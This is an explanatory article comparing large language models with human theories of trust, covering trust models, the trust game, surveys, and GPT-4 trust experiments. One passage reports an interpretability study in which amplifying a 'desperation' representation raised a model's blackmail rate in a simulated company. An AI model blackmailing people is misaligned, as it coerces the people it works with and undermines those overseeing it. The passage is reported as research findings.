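# Evaluating Whether Large Language Models Align with Human Models of Trust

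## Human models of trust and how trust is measured

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to act well. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied for decades what trust consists of, what raises or lowers it, and how it shows in people's behavior. A human trust model is a theory or measured pattern that describes any of these. More recently, researchers have begun comparing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with human trust models to see whether the programs treat trust as the theories describe it or as people do.

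Whether language models trust as people do matters partly because social scientists now use them as stand-ins for human participants in surveys and experiments. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, warn that this simulated judgement can diverge systematically from human judgement. A simulated participant who trusted strangers too readily would spoil a study of bargaining or credit. People also use language models for advice on whom to lend to or hire. Lerman and Dover give the example of a bank that asks a model how much to lend an applicant, where the amount implies a level of trust even though the bank didn't ask for a trust score. Other models work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. These agents have to act on some of the web pages, emails and reports they receive from other programs, often with no means of checking them.

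A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and by varying the description researchers can get something like a sample of people from a single model. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of trust in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers that computes 4,096 numbers for every token at each layer.

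### Five models of trust

Many later studies start from the workplace model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They defined trust as the willingness of one party (the trustor) to be vulnerable to the actions of another (the trustee), in the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

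The definition excludes several things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She takes no risk, so her cooperation is not evidence of trust. Predictability is not enough either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his behavior, but that makes them unwilling to bring him any. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk, but this is not trust because the risk comes from the weather, which cannot choose how to treat him.

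Mayer and colleagues attribute trustworthiness to ability, benevolence, and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a technician to do analysis but not to call an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good for reasons other than profit, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee follows principles the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursued profit at all costs would not count as having integrity unless the trustor shared that principle.

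Ability, benevolence and integrity each come in degrees and can vary independently. A knowledgeable and honest mentor who has no attachment to an employee might use her admission of a mistake to benefit the company at her expense. A kind mentor who does not understand the firm might tell the wrong person and seriously harm her. Trust also depends on the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable general willingness to trust others that differs from person to person. It determines how much someone trusts before knowing anything about the trustee, and it can tip the balance in mixed cases, such as a manager who is generous to the trustor but dishonest with everyone else. Mayer and colleagues also expect the weights of the three grounds to change over time. Integrity should matter most at first because third parties can vouch for it, while benevolence should matter more later because evidence of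 it builds up only through dealings with the person.

For measurement, the most important part of this model is its distinction between trust, the grounds for trust and the risk-taking that follows. Ability, benevolence and integrity are reasons to trust. Trust itself is a willingness, and the trustor runs a risk only when she acts on it, as when a supervisor hands an important account to a subordinate. She does so if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, which covers everything about the situation apart from her relationship with the trustee, including the possible gains and losses. Two supervisors who trust the same subordinate equally may therefore act differently because more is at stake with one account than with the other. If the subordinate handles the account well, the supervisor thinks better of his ability, benevolence or integrity, and trusts him more the next time. Mayer and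 colleagues conclude that researchers must measure risk-taking from actual behaviour, but need a survey or something similar to measure the willingness.

In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) defined trust by how much confidence someone has in what another person says, does and decides, and by how ready they are to act on that basis. He distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that the other person is reliable and competent, from affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond in which each person cares about the other's welfare and believes the other cares in return.

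Cognition-based and affect-based trust have different causes in McAllister's framework. A colleague's record of doing the job, professional credentials, and cultural or ethnic similarity should all raise cognition-based trust. Affect-based trust should grow with frequent contact and with help that goes beyond the job, since such help is hard to attribute to duty or reward. A manager who lacks cognition-based trust in a colleague checks up on him, asks for things well ahead of time and puts requests in writing, whereas a manager with strong affect-based trust pays attention to what the colleague needs and helps unasked. Some cognition-based trust usually has to come first, because a favour from somebody with no record of reliability looks like ingratiation. Once affect-based trust is strong, though, it can persist even when the evidence of reliability no longer supports it, and people explain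 lapses away.

McAllister tested these ideas on 194 managers and professionals, and the distinction has become standard, but researchers disagree about how to measure it. In a 2023 critical review and meta-analysis, Legood and colleagues advised researchers studying affect-based trust not to use McAllister's definitions and scales, which they argued do not adequately separate feeling from judgement.

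McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998) asked how people with little or no shared history come to trust each other. As Debnath and colleagues summarize it, initial trust depends on a disposition to trust people in general, beliefs about the particular trustee's competence, benevolence and integrity, and institution-based trust, which is reliance on the rules and systems surrounding the two parties. The disposition resembles Mayer and colleagues' propensity, and the beliefs resemble their three grounds, but institution-based trust is new. A patient who meets her surgeon on the morning of the operation knows almost nothing about him, but she can rely on the hospital and the licensing board.

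The computer scientist Stephen Marsh (1994) wanted a form of trust with which artificial agents could calculate. His model has three levels. Basic trust is an agent's overall disposition, general trust is its trust in a particular other agent, and situational trust is its trust in that other agent for a particular purpose. (Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.) Values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1, since in Marsh's view blind trust involves no weighing of the other party and so is not trust. The central formula is a product:

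situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility, between −1 and 1, is what the trustor stands to gain. Importance, between 0 and 1, is how much the matter means to her at the time. She estimates general trust from similar dealings in the past.

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to let Ben finish a report. She puts the utility at 0.8 and the importance at 0.5, and on three similar occasions her trust in Ben stood at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If she takes the average, 0.6, her situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. She then compares this with a cooperation threshold:

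threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

With a perceived risk of 0.3 and a perceived competence of 0.9, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Her trust exceeds this, so she hands over the report. If she had put the risk at 0.9, the threshold would have been 0.30 and she would have kept the report.

Marsh accounts for temperament by letting agents interpret the same history differently. An optimist uses the best past value, a pessimist uses the worst, and a realist might use the average.

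| Ana's temperament | General trust used | Situational trust | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.083 | Hands over the report |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.100 | Hands over the report |
| Pessimist | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.125 | Keeps it |

The precision is useful, partly because it exposes faults. Importance appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. Doubling it doubles both Ana's trust and her threshold, and her decision stays the same. Marsh also offers a version in which importance lowers the threshold, for jobs that have to get done. Another fault is that two negatives multiply to a positive, so the model can count an agent as trusting somebody it distrusts in a situation that would harm it. Marsh pointed out the problem with negative values himself.

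Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone also wrote with artificial agents in mind, but they treat trust as a mental state. Debnath and colleagues describe it as a set of beliefs about the trustee's competence, willingness and predictability, tied to the trustor's goals. For example, Ana wants a report done by Friday, and she believes that Ben can write it, intends to, and will. If she stopped caring about the report, she would still have an opinion of Ben, but she would no longer be trusting him with anything. New information changes her trust by changing one of these beliefs. Debnath and colleagues consider this kind of theory more expressive than a numerical one such as Marsh's, but much harder to build into software at scale.

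### The trust game

Economists mostly study trust by watching people risk money. Their standard experiment is the trust game, or investment game, from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). According to EconPort's handbook page of the same name, two anonymous players each started with $10. The trustor could send any part of hers to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The trustee then decided how much to send back, which ended the game.

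Suppose the trustor sends $6. The trustee receives $18 on top of his own $10. If he returns $8, the trustor finishes with 10 − 6 + 8 = $12 and the trustee with 10 + 18 − 8 = $20, so both have gained. The return ratio, the share of the multiplied sum that the trustee sends back, is 8 ÷ 18, or about 0.44. In general, a trustor who sends s dollars and gets back a share r of the multiplied sum ends with 10 − s + 3rs dollars, which exceeds 10 only if r is greater than one third. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the return ratio to measure trustworthiness.

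A purely self-interested trustor sends nothing. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* sets out the argument for such games in general, starting from the last move. The trustee ends up richer by keeping everything he has received, and with no further round to come he has no reason to return any of it. A trustor who foresees this knows that r will be zero and that she will finish with 10 − s dollars, so her best choice is s = 0. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach. Both players finish with $10, but they would have had $40 to divide if she had sent the full $10. The prospect of repeated play can change the calculation, because a trustee then has future transfers to lose.

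Berg and colleagues designed the game to remove the ordinary safeguards. The players interacted only once, could sign no contract and could not punish each other, and a double-blind procedure prevented anyone from connecting a decision with the person who made it. Still, EconPort reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five trustors sent all $10. Of the 28 trustees whose trustors sent more than a dollar, 12 returned more than the trustor had sent and another 12 returned a dollar or nothing. Trustors lost about 50 cents on average. In a second version, the players first read a summary of what the earlier group had done. On average, trustors in this version sent about the same amount, $5.36, but came out $1.10 ahead.

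In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 replications of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent about half of what they had, and the mean return ratio was about 0.37. If the amount sent is tripled, trustors get back about $1.11 for each dollar sent at that ratio. Ashraf et al. (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that trustors lose money on average in many experiments, as they did in the first one. Average results evidently fall slightly above or below break-even.

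Researchers usually compare a language model's behavior in the same game with these human averages, but the averages vary with the experimental set-up. According to *Trust games*, people send less when they play against a simulated counterpart or when the experimenter pays out at random. Johnson and Mislin found that the return ratio depends partly on the multiplier. Comparisons with a language model have to account for these effects, because the model usually plays for hypothetical money with a partner who exists only in the prompt.

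The amount sent also may not measure trust alone. A person may send $5 because she expects $7 back, or because she is content to give a stranger $5. To separate the two motives, experimenters compare the trust game with a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot return anything. Ashraf et al. cite two such studies, both of which attributed only a fairly small part of the money sent to expected repayment. If that is right, a language model could match the human average through generosity alone, and the amount sent would not show this.

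### Questionnaires

The other common method is to ask people how much they trust others. The best-known question comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It asks whether most people "can be trusted" or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them. Between 1972 and 1996, about 40 per cent of respondents chose the first answer. Psychologists use longer scales, such as Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, published in 1967. It has 25 items, including "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises".

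Both measure propensity to trust, because their items are about people in general. Other questionnaires measure trust in a particular trustee. Mayer and Davis published one in 1999 to go with the 1995 model, and Lerman and Dover used four items based on it to measure trust in a manager. Even questionnaires about a particular trustee may measure different things. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024) distinguishes trust attitudes, which are positive expectations of others, from trust intentions, which are the willingness to be vulnerable to them, and a scale with "trust" in its title may measure either one.

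In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) tested how well survey answers about trust predict behavior. They gave a long questionnaire to 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them took part in the experiments. Their trust game differed somewhat from the original. Trustors had $15, the experimenters doubled the money instead of tripling it, and partners met before they played.

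Students who said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including Rotter's scale, ten had no significant relation to the amount sent. The two that did asked specifically about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent about $2.21 more. Questions about past behavior predicted the amount sent better than most questions about attitudes. An index of how often students lent money or possessions to friends, or left their door unlocked, had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

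Answers to the attitude questions predicted students' own trustworthiness rather than their trust in others. An index of General Social Survey answers correlated at 0.34 with how much money the student gave back as a trustee. People who say that others are trustworthy appear to be partly describing themselves.

Glaeser and colleagues rightly cautioned against reading too much into this result. The standard error on the 22 cents was over a dollar, so a true difference of two dollars would fit the data. In addition, 71 per cent of trustors sent the whole $15, which left little variation for any question to predict. The study therefore does not prove that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated, but it does show that the link is loose. Two measures of trusting behaviour were also only loosely related to each other. The students put a price on having an experimenter drop an envelope, addressed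 to them and containing $10, in a public place, and those prices correlated at only 0.16 with the amount sent in the trust game.

If a language model's questionnaire answers don't match its play in the trust game, that alone doesn't make it unlike a person, since people's answers and play can also differ.

### Where the models disagree

All five models include the trustee's ability or competence, and in all of them the trustor depends on someone whose conduct she cannot be sure of. The models differ on points that a researcher has to settle before comparing a language model with any of them.

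Theories of trust differ on whether the stakes affect trust itself. Mayer and colleagues treat the stakes as part of perceived risk, so trust can stay the same when the stakes change. In Marsh's model, situational trust depends on what the trustor stands to gain and how much it matters, so trust should change too. A researcher could compare the two theories by describing the same borrower to a language model twice, first with a request for $100 and then with a request for $10,000. If the language model gave the borrower the same trust rating both times but was less willing to lend the larger amount, its answers would fit Mayer and colleagues' theory better than Marsh's.

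The models also treat safeguards differently. In the McKnight model, rules and guarantees help to produce trust between strangers. Mayer and colleagues argue that strict controls can hinder the growth of trust, because the trustor cannot tell whether good conduct comes from character or from compliance. Both accounts allow a trustor to hand over money more readily once a contract protects her. They differ on whether she also trusts the other party more, which the amount she hands over does not show.

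Trust based on feeling is harder to evaluate in a language model. Only McAllister treats an emotional bond as a separate foundation of trust. Benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model is similar, but it is the trustor's belief about how the trustee feels, and one line in a prompt can supply the evidence for it. A bond needs a shared history, which a language model does not have with a person first introduced in a prompt. Researchers can write such a history into the prompt and see whether the model's answers then follow McAllister's pattern, for instance by judging a friend's lapse much less harshly than a colleague's. This would not show whether anything in the model corresponds to the bond.

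The anonymous trust game tests only a small part of these theories. The trustor knows nothing of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, so she can rely only on her general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity, McKnight calls disposition, and Marsh calls basic trust. To test whether a language model bases its trust on those three qualities, researchers have to describe a trustee for it to judge. The game is even less able to measure the beliefs that matter to Castelfranchi and Falcone, because two trustors who each send $5 may differ completely in what they believe about the trustee's competence and intentions. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask about those beliefs or, with a language model, look for them in the activations.

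## What it means for a language model to align with a human trust model

Researchers who report that a language model aligns with people on trust may mean only that it sends about the same amount as people do in the trust game, or they may mean that something inside the model represents trust and drives its decisions. At least seven different claims fall in this range, which runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

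| Claim | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Same average | The model sends about as much as people do, on average |
| Same spread | Its amounts vary as much as people's do |
| Same direction | What raises people's trust also raises the model's |
| Same size | It raises the model's trust by about as much |
| Same change over time | Over repeated dealings, the model's trust grows, breaks and recovers as people's does |
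| Same internal relations | Concepts that people or a theory relate closely are also close together in the model's activations |
| Internal cause | Changing the model's representation of trust changes its decisions |

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, use "behavioral alignment" to mean similarity between language models and humans in the factors that affect trust and in how trust develops over time. Representational alignment is similarity in their internal relations.

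### How a model can pass one test and fail the next

Suppose people send an average of $5 in a trust game, and so do two models. A researcher then adds a sentence to the instructions telling the trustor that the trustee gave half the money back to an earlier partner. The results below are invented. The standard deviation measures how far amounts typically lie from the average.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
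|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Standard deviation | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| Average after the good report | $7 | $9 | $5 |

Model A sends $5 every time, so a study that used it in place of people would have no cautious or generous participants. It responds to the good report in the right direction, but twice as strongly as people do. Model B has the right spread but doesn't respond to the report. A model can therefore pass a test further down the list without passing the ones above it.

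Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, showed the same thing with real data. They compared language models with Korean shoppers who had said in 2010 how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. For reference, they added artificial predictors. One always gave the human average for each promotion, so it matched all the averages but had no spread. Another ignored the promotions and always reproduced the overall spread of human answers. On the number of packs, this second predictor came closer to the human distributions than any language model. Its answers would have had to move by about 0.64 packs on average to match people's, compared with 1.47 for the best language model.

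Researchers often don't check whether models vary as much as people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews simulation studies, 14 of which had human data for comparison. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found that the models varied too little.

In practice, language models can also match the direction of a human effect without matching its size. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a project that reran 156 psychology and management experiments on language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but the effects were larger on average than in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Low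 variation in the models' responses may be part of the reason, since Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that it inflates significance. If every simulated trustor sends almost exactly $5, a difference of ten cents between two groups can be statistically significant.

A model can respond in the right direction without weighing the evidence as people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. The theory they were testing predicts that people give less weight to price and more to quality when buying a treat. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was framed as a treat. But in the ten models whose weighting they could measure, only 26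 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both the lower weight on price and the higher weight on quality. The same could happen with trust. McAllister's theory predicts that people excuse a friend's lapses more readily than a colleague's, and a model could trust the friend more, as people do, without excusing the friend's lapses more readily.

These single-round tests don't measure how trust changes over time. Suppose the researcher adjusts Model A until it responds to the good report as people do, then has it play ten rounds with one partner, who keeps all the money in round three. People might then send less and raise the amount slowly, while the model might go straight back to sending $5.

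Researchers can compare internal relations in two systems whose inner workings look nothing alike by using representational similarity analysis, a common method described in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023). The researcher takes a set of items, such as the concepts of honesty, skill, risk and betrayal, and records how different each pair is within one system. She does the same for the other system and correlates the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that both systems arrange the concepts similarly. According to the same paper, closer representational alignment does not always bring closer behavior, and image-recognition models that perform better often match human judgments of similarity worse.

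A representation can also exist without affecting what a model does. A car's speedometer tracks its speed, but moving the needle by hand won't make the car go faster. To find out whether a representation of trust affects decisions, researchers have to change it and see whether the decisions change. Lin requires such an intervention before anyone claims that a model works the way a human mind does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) summarizes a precedent from research on emotion. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a representation of desperation in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suppressed one of calm. In a simulated company, the model's rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 per cent, and the opposite change reduced it to zero.

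### Theories and people as standards

A researcher can compare a model with a theory of trust or with people's measured behavior, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. A short program that computes Marsh's formula would align perfectly with Marsh's theory but would not behave like a person. People misread instructions, get tired, and take a liking to someone without knowing why. A theory such as Mayer and colleagues' deliberately omits most of this because it is meant to identify the main causes of trust, not to predict every decision.

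A model can fit a theory of trust better than people do. Lerman and Dover found that ability, benevolence and integrity explained much more of the variation in the models' decisions than in those of their human participants. They suggest that the models may be consistently mapping descriptive words to judgments, rather than forming a belief about a person as people do. The design of such experiments probably also improves the fit, because the prompt describes the trustee largely in the theory's own terms and gives the model little else to use beyond details such as age, gender and religion. The models were probably also trained on a good deal of text about the theory.

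Hullman and colleagues note that when researchers compare language models with the predictions of economic theory, the models are often more rational than people. A very close fit to a theory can therefore be a sign that a model does not behave like a person.

Human behavior is also a difficult standard to use, because measurements of it are noisy. Glaeser and colleagues' result for the question of whether most people can be trusted was so imprecise that a model could fit it with either no difference in the amounts sent or a difference of two dollars. Hullman and colleagues found that few studies of simulated participants account for this noise.

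The right standard depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), anyone who uses a model to make claims about people must show that the model corresponds to them. If the researcher is studying the model itself, its differences from human behavior are also informative.

### Disposition, imitation and prediction

The wording of the prompt also matters because it can elicit three different things. "You have $10. How much do you send?" elicits the model's own disposition, meaning what it tends to do when the prompt doesn't give it anyone to imitate. "You are Maria, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. How much do you send?" elicits an imitation, and "How much do people usually send?" elicits a prediction. The three answers can differ without being inconsistent. For example, an economist who would send nothing to a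 stranger may know that most people send about half.

A disposition has no correct answer, but it should at least stay the same when the question is reworded. Small changes can greatly affect a model's answers. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track a character's false beliefs, in which its accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. An imitation of Maria should match people like Maria, which is harder than matching a stereotype of them. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which models given a social identity answered more like outsiders' expectations of that group than like its members. A prediction should match what people actually do.

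Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models on both simulation and prediction, using gambles rather than trust games. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone maximizing expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $5. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 similar problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked models to predict what a participant would choose or what share of participants would choose each option, or to make the choice themselves.

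When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's own choices were nearly as rational as its predictions, with a correlation of 0.90. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.61 with people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, most models' predictions followed the rule less closely but didn't match people's choices any better. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to human choices.

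In a second experiment, the models saw 47 choices between bundles of candy, or between electric shocks, and judged how strongly each choice showed that the chooser liked a particular item. For the candies, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also assume that others choose rationally when they interpret others' choices, so the models made the same mistake as people here. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment with human expectations from alignment with human behavior, and propose training separate models for each.

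The study has limits that matter for trust research. In the simulation prompt, Liu and colleagues asked the model what "you" would choose, so they measured its own disposition at least as much as its imitation of anyone, although the results held up when they added demographic profiles. They also had no human predictions for the same gambles, so they could not say whether people would have made the same errors. The models date from 2024, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering still maximize expected gains when they are not told how to choose.

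If this tendency carried over to the trust game, it would affect the spread of the amounts sent more obviously than their average. A trustor who cared only about expected money would send all $10 if she expected a return ratio above one third, and nothing if she expected less. If half of a group of simulated trustors sent $10 and the other half sent nothing, the average would still be $5.

### Whether a model can trust at all

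A skeptic may object that these comparisons are pointless because a language model cannot trust anyone. The argument goes like this:

1. To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to that party.
2. A trustor is vulnerable only if it has something it cares about that the other party could harm.
3. A language model cares about nothing, so nothing a trustee does can harm it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot trust.

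The first premise is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), also began from "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Baier supports the second premise by noting that we trust people with things we value and cannot look after alone, such as our health, our children and our reputation. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that the trustor must see the harm as both undesirable and possible. The third premise is supported by the fact that no money changes hands when a model plays the trust game in a prompt, so the model is no worse off if the trustee keeps everything. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) describes Mayer and colleagues' view as being that there can be cooperation without vulnerability, but not trust.

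Baier also distinguished trust, which depends on the other party's good will, from mere reliance. Kant's neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. Similarly, customers may keep buying from the local shop after a poisoning scare because they count on its owner's concern for profit, so they rely on him without necessarily trusting him. By this standard, even a model with something to lose would trust the other party only if it depended on their good will, and the amount it sends does not show whether it is depending on good will or on something else.

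Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to give a model a real incentive. The experimenter told a GPT-3.5 model that he would buy a fixed number of tokens of its services if it wrote "B", or between zero and three times that number if it wrote "A". The model chose "A", the trusting option, in 103 of 110 games with real purchases and in 26 of 110 hypothetical games. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 77 and 45.

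This does little to answer the objection. The money went to OpenAI, and the model had no way of checking whether anyone had paid, so it could tell the real and hypothetical games apart only by their wording. The number of tokens at stake also had no detectable effect on its choices, which would be odd if it wanted the tokens.

Models that work as agents give a better reason to think something may be at stake. If an agent with access to a bank account pays a forged invoice, the user loses money. This shows that the user is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the model is.

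Most researchers who study trust in language models avoid the dispute and define trust by what it does. Lerman and Dover write about "emulated" trust, which one can infer from a model's output. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, count an assistant as trusting a user when it acts on a claim that it cannot verify. Suppose a user says that she has backed up her files and asks how to wipe the disk. A trusting assistant gives the command, while a distrusting one still helps, but in a way that will do no damage if the backup doesn't exist. Under this definition, the vulnerability lies in the answer, which goes wrong if the claim is false. Philosophers proposed something similar for software before large language models existed. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes Mariarosaria Taddeo's account of "e-trust" between artificial agents, which decide whether to trust entirely by rational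 calculation.

The functional definition makes no claim that the model can be hurt or feel betrayed, and Lasnier and colleagues explicitly make none about its subjective experience. Much of what the definition covers is reliance in Baier's sense. It is still worth studying, because a bank that asks a model how much to lend needs to know what raises or lowers the amount, whether or not the model has anything to lose.

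The claim is still hard to prove when trust is defined by its function. Anthropic's researchers concluded from the work on desperation and calm that Claude has "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross object that emotions do more than shape what a person says. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they found no evidence of such changes in Claude. Trust has other functions too. According to McAllister, a manager who trusts a colleague's competence checks up on him less, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. A model that sent a partner $10 and then demanded proof of everything he said would reproduce only some of the functions trust has in people.

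### Human trust and good values

Developers usually use "alignment" to mean value alignment, the effort to make a model safe, helpful and in keeping with good values. A model that trusted exactly as people do could fail at this. McAllister expected people to put more trust in the competence of colleagues who share their cultural or ethnic background, and a loan adviser that copied this would favor some applicants over others for no good reason. People also fall for fraud, and an agent that was just as easily fooled would put users' money at risk if they gave it a bank card.

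The opposite problem arises when researchers use models as stand-ins for people. Someone who wants to simulate discrimination in lending needs simulated lenders who discriminate as much as real ones do. Hullman and colleagues report that in the project with 156 experiments, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. Training models to avoid prejudiced answers may be part of the reason, though the figures alone can't confirm this.

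A model can differ from people and still be unfair. In Lerman and Dover's experiments, age, gender and religion affected the models' decisions more strongly and more systematically than they affected the human participants' decisions.

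## One-shot trust games: GPT-4 compared with people

In 2024, Xie and colleagues asked whether language models could stand in for people in experiments on trust, and concluded that GPT-4 largely could. Later researchers have reused their prompts, extended their games and disputed their conclusion. The models they tested are long out of date, since OpenAI released the strongest, GPT-4, in 2023. Their method is still worth studying because they not only compared average amounts but also changed the rules of the trust game to find out what the amounts depended on.

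### The experiment

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. One is Jamal Thompson, a 32-year-old police officer in Los Angeles. They instructed the model to forget that it was an AI and answer as the persona. Besides GPT-4, they tested four weaker OpenAI models and six open ones, three sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1 so that the answers would vary.

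In the basic game, the prompt paired the persona with an anonymous player under the usual rules. The persona started with $10, any money it sent was tripled, and the other player could return any amount. Before choosing how much to send, the model had to write out the persona's beliefs, desires and intentions, a framework from older work on software agents. One GPT-4 persona said it believed in the goodness of humanity and gave all $10. Another, an analyst who mentioned knowing nothing about the other player, gave $5.

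Xie and colleagues counted a model as showing trust if it sent a positive amount, up to its full $10, and its written reasoning explained that amount. Most models met this standard easily. Llama2-7b, the smallest Llama, often named amounts outside the limit.

The study's human figures all come from four earlier experiments, in which different people played for real money, so some of the differences between people and GPT-4 may come from how the experimenters ran each study. For the basic game, Xie and colleagues used an experiment by James Cox, in which people sent an average of $5.97. GPT-4 sent $6.90. Cox's participants sent more than the half that Johnson and Mislin found to be typical.

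### Expected repayment

Xie and colleagues used the dictator game to separate expected repayment from generosity. In their version, the experimenter still triples whatever the trustor sends, so the difference between the amounts sent in the trust game and the dictator game estimates how much of the money depended on expected repayment.

People sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, while GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30. If the difference between the games measures expected repayment, it accounted for $2.40, or 40 per cent, of what people sent in the trust game and $0.60, or 9 per cent, of what GPT-4 sent. Because both people and GPT-4 sent less in the dictator game, Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates repayment as people do.

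The evidence for GPT-4's drop is weak. The p-value, the probability of a drop at least this large if the change of rules had no effect, was 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.10.

GPT-4's generosity is more striking than the drop. The prompt does not mention any other money for the recipient, so a gift of $2.50 would leave both players with $7.50. But GPT-4's average gift leaves the persona with $3.70 and the recipient with $18.90.

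The prompt's wording may have made the drop smaller. The dictator prompt leaves out the clause about returning money but doesn't state that the other player can't return any. A model that recognized the set-up could still have responded as if repayment were possible. Adding one sentence to say that it wasn't would have ruled this out.

Weaker models matched the human tendency less well. Five of the nine models in the statistical comparison showed no significant difference between the two games. Llama2-13b showed a significant difference, but Xie and colleagues list it among the models without the human tendency, so it presumably sent more when repayment was impossible.

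### Risk

To test how models respond to risk, Xie and colleagues used a game that Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2004. If the trustor refuses to trust the trustee, both players get $10. If she trusts him and he honors her trust, both get $15. If he betrays her, she gets $8 and he gets $22. The game measures her minimum acceptable probability, which is how likely he must be to honor her trust before she will take the risk.

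If the trustee honors her trust with probability p, trusting earns her on average

15p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 7p dollars.

This equals the safe $10 when 7p = 2, so the break-even probability is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A trustor who cared only about her average winnings would trust above that probability and refuse below it. A trustor who dislikes risk or betrayal would need a higher probability, and a generous trustor might accept a lower one because the other player gains whenever she trusts him.

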